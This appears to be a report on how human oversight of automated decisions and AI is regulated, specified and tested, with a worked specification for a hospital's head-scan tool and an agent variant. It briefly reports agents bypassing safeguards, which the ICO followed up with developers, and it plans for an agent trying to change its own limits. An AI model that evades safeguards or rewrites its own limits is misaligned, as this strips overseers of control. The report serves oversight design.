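Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a specific suspect generally also need authorisation from a court or similar authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. This applies even where the law exempts them from the two-person rule.

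### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions, for cases where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

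The word "solely" could have made Article 22 easy to avoid, since a company would only need someone to click "accept". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly limited this tactic in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores lenders used when deciding whether to grant loans. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even when the person at the lender has real power to decide otherwise.

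Under the ruling, influence matters as well as authority, so the test is more demanding than a rule that someone must be able to say no. It is also harder to apply. How often a lender follows the score proves as little as an approval rate does, so a court would need to know more about the cases, such as what happened when an applicant had a low score but strong evidence in their favour.

Regulators have an easier task when no person was involved in a decision. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million. *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, explains that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human intervention. Euronext reported that the incidents dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that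 it had never automated permanent deactivations. Even in this simpler case, the parties disagreed about whether a person had been involved, and logs kept for only six months would have been gone long before the fine.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK changed its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, most of which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a right of challenge. Organisations can automate significant decisions more freely if they offer safeguards, but tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

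The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should take the relevant data into account and assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome. The reviewer should also have the training to understand the system and the authority to change its result. The review must happen before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

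The guidance also rules out occasional spot checks, because decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Suppose a lender uses a filter that sends 50 of 1,000 loan applications to a person. The other 950 decisions are solely automated, even if this is a sensible use of the person's attention. The lender can still make them lawfully, but it owes those applicants the safeguards.

Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in August 2026 that the ICO planned to issue final guidance that summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Many employers seem to fall short of the draft guidance. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and, according to A&O Shearman, found that they often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight.

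#### California

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about consumers. Under the test for human involvement, quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. The CPPA, the state's privacy agency, has confirmed that the rules also cover technology that uses AI.

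A loan officer who knows the scoring system well, reads each file and nearly always follows the score would probably pass the Californian test. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the same officer's decisions might still count as automated if the score effectively determines them. The UK draft falls somewhere between the two because it requires the review to have an "actual impact on the outcome" but does not define how much impact is enough.

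| Law | Trigger | Required human role | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A provider supplies, or a deployer uses, a high-risk system | Monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| AI Act, two-person rule | A deployer wants to act on a remote biometric match | Two people separately verify and confirm the match | The rule names no separate record |
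| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | Influence the decision, so that the automated result does not settle it | Article 22 names no specific record |
| UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft guidance | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Review each case before the decision takes effect, with training and authority to change it | A record of how the person was involved |
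| California's regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Understand and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision | The definition names no specific record |

These tests describe a reviewer who could catch errors, but none sets a detection rate or false alarm rate that the reviewer must meet.

The data protection tests also give businesses an incentive to appoint a reviewer to avoid duties to consumers. National Law Review explains that a business with enough human involvement falls outside California's rules, so its consumers don't have the rights those rules provide to opt out of automated processing and to learn how it was used. If the reviewer does the job badly and no one finds out, the consumer gets neither a proper human decision nor the protections that apply to an automated one. A lender that openly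 automates its decisions and hires good people to hear appeals may treat its customers better.

### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14 mentions automation bias only in its list of what providers must do. Laux and Ruschemeier find that this fits poorly with the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface, the instructions and how the system presents information, but the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and how employees answer for their decisions. Some causes, such as a reviewer's personality or poor sleep, are only partly in anyone's control.

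They argue that deployers should share the duty. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and supported, and it would be odd if that requirement excluded the one bias the Act names. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it explicitly, and a deployer could dispute it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty. They think the law demands more, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and an untested measure may have no effect. If a court agreed, providers would need some evidence that their measures reduce automation bias.

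Proving a breach would still be difficult. One wrong decision doesn't prove that a reviewer was biased, since a careful person might have made the same mistake. Researchers usually detect automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and repeating a workplace's decisions as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information reviewers received or time stamps that suggest inattention.

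An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example in which the provider considers its system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, which is unfair by the provider's measure. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably think that such small numbers prove little. EU discrimination law also doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. If the overseer accepts the list, it isn't clear that they have made an error, let alone a biased one.

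The focus on automation bias could also lead a provider worried about liability to design an interface that encourages overseers to reject more outputs. This would reduce blind acceptance, but overseers would also reject more correct outputs, which would harm deployers and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm in order to keep people in charge. They would like the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on both kinds of error.

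### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green's 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by computers, some emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and others require meaningful oversight. All of them assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support this assumption.

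If Green is right, these policies not only fail but also shield agencies from criticism for using unreliable systems. A benefits agency that wants to use an unreliable fraud detector can answer its critics by promising that an official will review every result. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the agency can blame the official's judgement instead of its own decision to use the system.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who currently have to prove that oversight fails.

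Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic about the evidence. They accept much of Green's criticism but cite studies in which operators caught automated errors, and designs that helped them do so. These examples weaken any claim that oversight can't work, but the proposal largely stands, since an agency with a good design should be able to produce the evidence.

A more practical difficulty is that proper tests require time and expertise, and results from one setting may not apply to another, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note. A small town might give up a useful system because it couldn't afford the study. Several towns that use the same system in similar ways could share a study, though each would still need to check that its own reviewers had comparable time and training.

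Johann Laux offers a different reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Laux agrees that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes planning for this instead of trusting them to do well. Democracies likewise hold elections and allow appeals to courts because even well-chosen officials may fail or abuse their power. Laux's principles for AI oversight include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they hold the role, having people decide together, and keeping decisions open to review.

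Laux also distinguishes decisions that can't be made without a person from decisions that the AI makes and a person may correct. A sentence that a judge passes after reading a risk score is an example of the first kind, and an automatic parking fine that an official can reverse is an example of the second. Distrust calls for different measures in each case. The judge might have to give written reasons specific to the defendant's case, while the parking office might need an independent check of fines that no one contested.

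These measures would make failing oversight easier to detect, which answers part of Green's objection, but they don't guarantee that the additional people will do better. A second reviewer who sees the same misleading screen may make the same mistake, and a panel that discusses 200 cases in ten minutes offers little protection. Laux's measures therefore work best alongside the evidence that Green asks for.

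Much of the research described earlier supports Green's doubts about reviewers, but it provides less evidence on whether oversight rules lead agencies to buy systems they would otherwise reject. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without such rules. The danger seems greatest in public services, because a family can't take its benefits claim elsewhere.

### Who takes the blame when oversight fails

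Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although a control room light had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed.

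The operator is easy to blame because their action is the last one before the harm and usually the most visible. Within minutes, an investigator can identify the reviewer who approved a wrongful refusal, but it takes much longer to learn that a manager had doubled the reviewer's caseload, or that a designer had left the most important fact off the screen two years earlier.

The conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues offer a fairer way to divide responsibility. When an overseer lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control, responsibility should pass to whoever could have provided whatever was missing and did not.

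Suppose the hiring system described earlier gives a good applicant a low score because of poor audio, and a hiring manager accepts the score and rejects the applicant. If the provider knew about the problem and didn't disclose it, the provider bears most of the responsibility. If the provider warned the employer, but the employer gave the manager less than a minute per applicant and no access to the recordings, most of the responsibility shifts to the employer. If the manager had time, saw a warning about the audio and ignored it to get home early, the manager deserves much of the blame.

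Real cases will often involve several of these failures at once, and one party's share of the responsibility need not eliminate another's. The provider is best placed to find faults that appear across many customers, design usable controls and keep good records. The deployer decides whether to use the system, how many people oversee it, what authority they have and when to suspend it. The overseer can then fairly be expected to do the assigned checks honestly and to report when conditions make them impossible. A written role definition can make these expectations explicit before anything goes wrong.

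Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act place duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. This gives overseers some protection from being blamed for failures they had little control over, though an employer can still discipline them under its own rules. Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how a court would distinguish a provider's breach of Article 14 from a deployer's breach of Article 26 when both contributed to automation bias. Under the GDPR, the deployer is normally responsible for the personal data it processes, and a provider that only supplies the system does not share that responsibility without a specific contract.

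By contrast, the SCHUFA ruling made the company that produced the score answerable under Article 22, even though the lender dealt with the customer, because the court treated the score itself as the decision. The more an output determines the final decision, the harder it is for its producer to argue that someone else made it.

Agents make responsibility harder to divide, since the business that uses an agent may know very little about how it chooses its steps. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) advises British companies that they are responsible when an agent handles personal data, and that its developer mostly is not. In October 2026, the ICO began collecting evidence on how businesses control such agents, and contacted several developers after reports of agents bypassing safeguards. A small company can choose which accounts an agent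 may use and can stop using it, but it can't redesign an agent that evades its own limits. If the company alone is answerable for that, the crumple zone problem recurs, with the developer's customer rather than an employee blamed for something it couldn't control.

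## How to write an oversight specification

Many organisations describe their oversight in one sentence, such as "a human reviews the output". If the hospital adopts that sentence for its head-scan tool, a radiologist who signs the report after two seconds complies with it just as fully as one who studies the scan for ten minutes. An auditor could prove a breach only by finding a report that nobody had opened.

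The sentence doesn't name a risk, so the radiologist may look for false flags when the greater danger is a missed bleed. It doesn't specify whether the radiologist sees earlier scans, can overrule the tool or has enough time to read. It also sets no target for the hospital to compare its results with. An oversight specification gives these details in writing, precisely enough for someone to check whether the hospital complies.

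### Rules for the AI and rules for the overseers

Software engineers also use "specification" for a file that limits what an AI agent may do. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's example for a small team of research agents, the lead agent may make at most 25 tool calls and start at most three helpers. The whole run may cost at most one dollar and last at most three minutes, and a person must approve before any agent writes a note.

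Software can enforce every line of that file, but the file covers only the agents. It sets when the software pauses for a person, but not who that person is, what they see, how long they have or how often they should be right. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's 150 runs of their prototype, a script approved every request. They acknowledge that the runs demonstrated the pauses and the record-keeping but did not evaluate human judgement. They also know of no widely adopted standard for what a reviewer should see when an agent pauses.

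An organisation that uses agents needs both documents, and each affects the other. A permission file with too many checkpoints can generate more requests than an overseer has time to review.

### What the template records

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing an oversight arrangement. It first covers the work being overseen: the task and its risks, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules. It then covers the oversight under four matching headings: the overseers' goals, their tools, the overseers themselves, and the organisation around them.

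Two of the smaller entries are easy to overlook, one for risks that the oversight creates, such as confusion about whom to alert, and one for ways the overseers' tools can fail. For example, a safety officer who relies on a dashboard should know whether its data arrive a day late.

The last part describes the process as a loop of four steps: monitoring, risk assessment, decision and intervention. The organisation records which signals overseers receive, how they interpret them and how often they check them. It also records how overseers assess the risk, which rules guide their decision, how they document it and what they can do to intervene. An intervention changes the work, so the overseers monitor again to see whether it helped.

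An organisation fills in the oversight and process parts separately for the real-time, systemic and compliance layers, because each can reveal problems that the others miss:

- In real time, the radiologist knows this patient's history and can correct the report before anyone acts on it, but can't tell from one scan whether the tool is getting worse.
- Systemic overseers, such as senior radiologists and safety staff, can notice a cluster of overrides after a software update. They find out later than the radiologist would, and an average can hide a few serious errors.
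- Compliance overseers can notice that the hospital has started using a tool approved for adults on children. Each result may look plausible and the monthly figures may stay steady, so only someone who checks the approval would find out.

### Trials in four fields

Groups of the template's own co-authors filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. They chose fields they knew well and kept the differences between their answers.

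The hiring group discovered the risk of diffuse responsibility between two overseers, mentioned earlier, when it wrote down roles and decision thresholds. Gaube and colleagues don't say which two, and their completed template lists three roles: a hiring manager, a technician and a compliance officer. But the template does show how the problem could arise. The technician and the compliance officer may each stop the scoring system at their own discretion, and each is supposed to warn the other. If scores fall for applicants whose first language isn't English, the technician could warn the compliance officer and wait for a decision while the compliance officer waits for the technician to act. A clearer version would require the technician to stop the system at a set threshold and the compliance officer to decide when it restarts.

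"Stop" isn't always a safe instruction. Air traffic controllers, for example, can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, but they can change the AI's recommendation, check with a pilot, or disable one function and work manually. Many organisations also have a basic backup that lets them land every aircraft if the main system fails.

With automated insulin delivery, the main overseer is usually the patient, who may be asleep while the system adjusts the dose. Loud alarms help, but people learn to ignore them if there are too many. Clinicians look for longer-term patterns at quarterly reviews. This group left out the compliance layer, as the template's instructions allow.

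The head-scan group completed all three layers but set no numerical targets. It listed "high diagnostic accuracy" as a desired outcome without defining "high". Gaube and colleagues report that the exercise clarified responsibilities and exposed dependencies in all four fields, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards. A hospital could complete the whole template truthfully even if its radiologists missed half of the tool's errors.

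### From gaps in responsibility to requirements

The template helps an organisation describe its arrangement but doesn't help it work out what to require. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, based on requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system must do. The method is to find people who carry responsibility without the knowledge or control to exercise it, and to turn each such gap into requirements.

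One example of an oversight specification covers an AI assistant that reviews contracts at a law firm. The analyst first describes how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see, both of which are low in this case. The analyst then describes each person's authority and involvement. A paralegal approves the assistant's suggestions, and a senior lawyer supervises the process.

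The analyst then compares the system with each role. The paralegal has to approve changes but can't check the reasoning behind them. The senior lawyer supervises the review, but it isn't clear that anyone is answerable for the assistant's behaviour. Finally, the analyst turns each gap into one requirement for the software and one for a person. The assistant must show its sources, its confidence and a short reason for each change, and the paralegal must verify that the evidence is adequate before approving. The assistant must also keep detailed logs, which the senior lawyer must audit periodically.

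A manager who wants to delete a requirement can trace it to the problem that prompted it and see what would go wrong without it. But terms like "adequate" and "periodically" are almost as hard to test as "a human reviews the output". A testable version might require the paralegal to open the cited source for every change to a liability clause.

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each person wrote requirements for two medical documentation tools, using a standard method for one and the new method for the other. Two experts rated the documents out of five without knowing which method had produced each one. The new method raised the average rating for consistency from 3.67 to 4.46, and the average for how clearly the documents linked requirements to their reasons rose by the same amount. Completeness barely changed (3.63 to 3.67), and the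 rating for how well the documents preserved the steps of the analysis fell slightly.

The method therefore seems to produce better-organised documents without finding many more problems. Even that gain may partly reflect practice, because participants used the standard method first in the procedure the paper describes. The experts also did not rate verifiability, which is the most important quality for oversight and which Mao and colleagues list among the qualities that an international standard expects of requirements.

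### A specification for the head-scan tool

The specification below is for an imaginary hospital, and all its numbers are illustrative. Many of them draw on *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026), which studied 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. Of these scans, 4.5% showed bleeding. The best of the three AI tools found 90.3% of the bleeds and wrongly flagged 1% of the scans without bleeding. The other two tools each missed more than a third of the bleeds.

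The imaginary hospital uses a tool as good as the best one and does 800 head scans a month, about as many as the Stockholm hospital. That is 9,600 scans a year, of which 432 show bleeding.

| Line | Requirement (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Scope | Emergency head scans of adults. The tool flags suspected bleeding and reorders the waiting list. |
| Risks | A bleed that both tool and radiologist miss; a bleed that waits behind flagged scans; treatment for a bleed that isn't there; a decline in accuracy, overall or for one group of patients |
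| Assigned people | The radiologist on shift checks every scan. A specialist re-reads trainees' scans within 24 hours. A senior radiologist re-reads 10% of scans reported as clear. The safety officer reviews results monthly. Each has a named deputy. |
| Information shown | Patient history, earlier images and the tool's flag from the start; the tool's marks on the image only after a first look; a warning when movement or recent surgery makes the tool less reliable; on unflagged scans, a note that the tool misses about one bleed in ten |
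| Maximum caseload | Five head scans per hour of reading, and 40 a day |
| Powers | The radiologist can reject any output, open any scan out of turn and switch the tool off for the rest of the shift, without asking permission. |
| Escalation | An unsure radiologist gets a second opinion within 15 minutes. The on-call radiologist takes any scans above the hourly limit. Two suspected tool errors in a shift go to the safety officer the same day. |
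| Response time | The radiologist opens flagged scans within 15 minutes and all others within 60. |
| Suspension | The radiologist switches the tool off if a result appears under the wrong patient's name. The clinical lead suspends it after eight known missed bleeds in a month, or if overseers catch fewer than 80% of its missed bleeds in a test. |
| Re-testing | Every six months, and after a software update, a new scanner, a change to the display or staffing, or two months in a row with bleeding in less than 3% or more than 6% of scans |

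#### Targets for catching errors

The hospital needs separate targets for missed bleeds and false flags, because an overall detection rate can hide a dangerous failure. In a year, the tool would miss about 42 bleeds and raise about 96 false flags. An overseer who rejected every false flag but caught none of the missed bleeds would still catch 70% of the errors.

| The tool's output | Expected per year | Target for overseers | Errors left if they just meet it |
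|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed | 42 | Catch at least 90% | 4 missed bleeds |
| False flag | 96 | Reject at least 95% | 5 false diagnoses |
| Correct flag | 390 | Wrongly reject no more than 1% | 4 missed bleeds |
| Correctly unflagged scan | 9,072 | Wrongly report bleeding in no more than 0.5% | 45 false diagnoses |

The 90% target is demanding but realistic. In Stockholm, radiologists worked without AI, and the published counts imply that first readers, typically trainees, found 10 of the 17 bleeds that the best tool missed. The specialists who re-read the scans found 15, or 88%.

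*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) reports even better results from 67 Moscow hospitals, where radiologists could see the AI's output. The radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed. However, the experts who decided the correct answers could see the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, so they may have overlooked bleeds that the radiologists and the AI also missed.

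The Moscow study also supports the targets for flags. The radiologists missed 12 of the 1,056 bleeds the AI had found, or 1.1%. The AI raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists raised four, so the radiologists rejected at least 98% of the false flags. The 95% target is lower because accepting a few more false flags does less harm than pressing radiologists to dismiss flags quickly. The 0.5% limit for unflagged scans is close to the Stockholm readers' rates of wrongly reported bleeding, which were 0.6% for first readers and 0.5% for second readers.

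If the overseers only just met these targets, the hospital would miss about eight of 432 bleeds a year and wrongly diagnose about 50 patients. The governance committee has to decide whether that is acceptable and sign its decision.

#### Caseload and response times

Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists took 8 minutes 25 seconds to read a clear head scan and 13 to 14 minutes to read one with a bleed. With bleeding in 4.5% of scans, the average is just under nine minutes, so five scans take about 43 minutes and leave 17 minutes of each hour for phone calls and interruptions. In a study described in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists took a little over a minute longer when the AI was wrong. This tool is wrong on about 1.4% of scans, so its errors add about a second to the average reading time.

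The daily limit of 40 is the hourly rate multiplied by eight hours. US laboratories have a similar limit for people who screen slides for cancer. The American Society for Cytotechnology (ASCT 2012) quotes the federal rule that no one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours and that employers must not treat this maximum as a target. Supervisors set a personal limit based on each screener's performance and reassess it at least every six months, and the hospital took its six-month testing interval from this practice. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposes to reduce the state's limit to 80 and to count only hours spent examining slides. If the hospital counted hours the same way, a radiologist who spends four hours on head scans could read no more than 20.

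The radiologist may be halfway through reading a scan with a bleed when a flagged scan arrives. Finishing the first scan takes up to 14 minutes, so 15 minutes is about the shortest response time that doesn't encourage rushing. The same applies to a second opinion. The 60-minute limit protects patients whose bleeds the tool missed. According to Khoruzhaya and colleagues, most bleeds that grow do so within 6 to 24 hours, while emergency departments take a median of 4.2 hours to produce a final report. The hospital receives about one head scan an hour, so one radiologist can usually meet the limit, and the on-call radiologist helps when several scans arrive together. Trainees' scans are re-read within 24 hours, also because bleeds can grow, whereas the Stockholm specialists took up to a few days.

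#### People and information

Less experienced readers need this second check because they are more easily misled. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. This is one reason to hide the tool's marks until the radiologist has taken a first look, as the MASAI breast screening trial did. But the flag is visible from the start because it changes the waiting list, and the heart-sound trial found no benefit from making doctors decide first, so the hospital should test this line of the specification before relying on it.

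Separate software could also give the warning about unreliable results. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) developed a set of models that rates how much confidence to place in each result from a commercial bleed detector, without access to the detector's inner workings. They note that hospitals commonly don't monitor radiology AI after installing it.

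The 10% re-reading comes from the same federal rule for slide screeners, whose fuller text appears on omb.report. For this hospital, it means about 76 scans a month, close to the 80 per AI system that the Moscow experts checked. However, if eight bleeds a year are missed, a 10% sample will contain about one of them. Re-reading can reveal a serious breakdown, but measuring the 90% target requires seeded errors, known errors that the hospital places among ordinary cases.

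#### When to suspend or re-test

The tool is expected to miss between three and four bleeds a month. If misses are independent, it would miss eight or more by chance about once every three years, so a limit of eight would seldom cause a needless suspension. If the tool began to miss a quarter of all bleeds, it would miss about nine a month and reach the limit in about two months out of three. The limit works only if someone finds the misses, so a second limit applies to the overseers. If they caught only 80% of the tool's missed bleeds, about eight a year would get past them, twice as many as if they met their target.

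A result under the wrong patient's name needs no statistical test, because the tool's other results may also be under the wrong names. Two suspected tool errors in one eight-hour shift would happen by chance about eight times a year. The safety officer can investigate that many, and some may be early signs of a fault.

A change in the mix of patients can make old test results irrelevant. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 38.4% of scans after major trauma showed bleeding, compared with 9.6% after minor trauma. A hospital that opens a trauma unit will therefore give its radiologists very different cases. The range of 3% to 6% corresponds to 24 to 48 bleeds a month at this hospital. A single month would fall outside this range by chance about one time in 20, so the rule requires two months in a row.

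### Which lines change for an AI agent

Suppose the hospital replaces the tool with the agent imagined earlier, which clears the night's backlog of head scans. It still needs named people, deputies and regular tests, but other lines of the specification have to change.

| Line | Change for the agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Attach the file that limits the agent's tools, data and actions. |
| Risks | Add work on the wrong patient's record, a page to the wrong doctor, and a correct result from an unsound method. |
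| Information shown | Show the original request, the plan, the agent's assumptions, and a link from each draft report to its scan. |
| Maximum caseload | Allow one run at a time per overseer, and no more than 20 approval requests per shift. |
| Powers | Add the power to pause the agent, undo its actions and withdraw its access to a system. |
| Response time | Treat an unanswered request as a refusal, and alert a deputy if the work is urgent. |
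| Targets | Set separate detection rates for bad plans, harmful steps and wrong results, and measure how often overseers repair the damage. |
| Suspension | Suspend the agent if it tries to change its own limits. |
| Re-testing | Re-test after any change to the model, its tools or its permissions. |

Separate targets are necessary because someone who catches bad plans may still miss harmful steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that even an overseer who sees every step may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. The survey recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they need, and whether the system recovers.

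No study has established a safe number of approval requests. The limit of 20 per shift is well below 50, the number of requests after which Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's supply-chain example, each run produced an average of 9.3 requests for human review. Two such runs would nearly reach an overseer's limit for the shift, so the hospital would need more overseers or a permission file with fewer checkpoints. Limiting each overseer to one run at a time is a cautious start, and the hospital could raise that limit if tests showed that people can follow more runs at once.

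### Do precise targets encourage box-ticking?

Radiologists who must meet a target for catching missed bleeds could game it by reporting a bleed whenever they have the slightest doubt. The specification guards against this by also limiting false diagnoses, but no set of targets can prevent every form of gaming. The hospital should also avoid tying individual radiologists' pay to the detection rate, since that would give them a reason to hide the misses that the safety officer needs to know about.

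The number may also be wrong. Slide screeners' limits rose when machines began to help them. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today, reports that US regulators allowed 200 slides a day with the first such device in 2003 and 170 with another five years later. The magazine has also published an argument that the limits for these machines are too high for most people, because reading faster cancels out the accuracy that the machines add. Nobody could have shown that "a reasonable number of slides" was too many, but critics could compare a precise limit with evidence on error rates, and New York can now propose a lower one.

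Vague rules don't prevent box-ticking either. "A human reviews the output" is easier to satisfy without effort than any line in the hospital's specification.

The second half of the objection, about harms that nobody foresaw, is harder to answer. The hospital could meet all four targets even if radiologists became so focused on bleeding that they overlooked more tumours. The Stockholm study could not have revealed this, because it excluded scans with tumours.

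The hospital can set targets only for harms it has thought of, so adding more targets would not solve this problem. It also needs a way to hear about harms it has not thought of. Langer and colleagues summarise a talk by the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami, who argues that formal audits often miss harms that the people affected discover for themselves, particularly in marginalised groups.

The hospital could therefore let patients, nurses and the doctors who order scans report anything that worries them, including problems that fit none of the listed risks. The safety officer would need protected time to investigate these reports, and the authority to add a risk to the list or ask the clinical lead to suspend the tool, even when every target is being met. The hospital should not set a target for the number of reports, because a department could lower the number by discouraging people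 from reporting.

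## How to test whether oversight works

A target such as catching 90% of missed bleeds is useful only if the hospital can find out whether its radiologists meet it. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check an oversight arrangement. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can watch overseers at work and count the errors they catch.

### Checklists and experiments

The sample checklist items in their paper cover a stop button, overseers' training and awareness of automation bias. An auditor could check all of this in an afternoon, but a radiologist who attended the training and can find the button may still accept a wrong result. Adding more detailed items on overseers' skills, the length of their shifts and much else still wouldn't show whether they catch errors.

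In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps overseers more. Experiments provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they are expensive because a reliable conclusion often takes several studies run by people trained in psychology or a similar field. A bank can also learn very little about its loan officers from an experiment with radiologists who read head scans.

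Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would save money, but it would miss the most dangerous case, in which a hospital passes the checklist easily and its radiologists still overlook bleeds. Deciding by the stakes would be safer. A checklist may be enough for a tool that sorts routine letters, but a tool whose errors can seriously harm people needs an experiment even when the checklist result is good.

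Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argues that organisations should use human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

Oversight can cost far more than testing it, so a bank that spends heavily on reviewers has good reason to find out what they catch. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, about three times as much as the model's own usage.

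The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes questions on whether institutions measure the error detection rate, plant anomalies, record how accurately and quickly operators respond, and periodically test how operators decide without the system. A tick shows that an institution ran such a test, but not how well its operators did. The EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance tool.

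### What the draft standards ask for

Technical standards could define a good enough test, but the European standard on human oversight is not finished. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The first part of the standard was originally due to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. It now covers only logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

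The table of contents of DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on risk scenarios, the time available to react, overload and testing for automation bias. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Each type needs a different test. An assessor could check what share of known errors a retrospective review finds, how quickly and correctly people respond to an alert, and whether someone monitoring continuously still notices errors at the end of a shift.

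None of the draft's headings mentions a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a sample size. The clause on testing for automation bias is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure. An assessor will probably be able to ask whether a provider tested for the bias, but may have to judge the quality of the test and the result with little help from the standard. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A hospital's caseload, which only the hospital manages, could therefore receive less attention than the tool's controls.

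The international standard ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment as a draft until 16 February 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so it is more likely to help an organisation design a test than to set a pass mark for auditors to apply.

### Separating ability from readiness to intervene

An overseer can miss errors because they can't tell them from correct outputs, or because they suspect an error and let it pass. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these causes using signal detection theory, with the AI's error as the signal. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the evidence they perceive. Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring this way, with overseers gathering evidence until it seems strong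 enough to justify intervening. Their judgement depends partly on the downsides they expect from an error or an intervention.

The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

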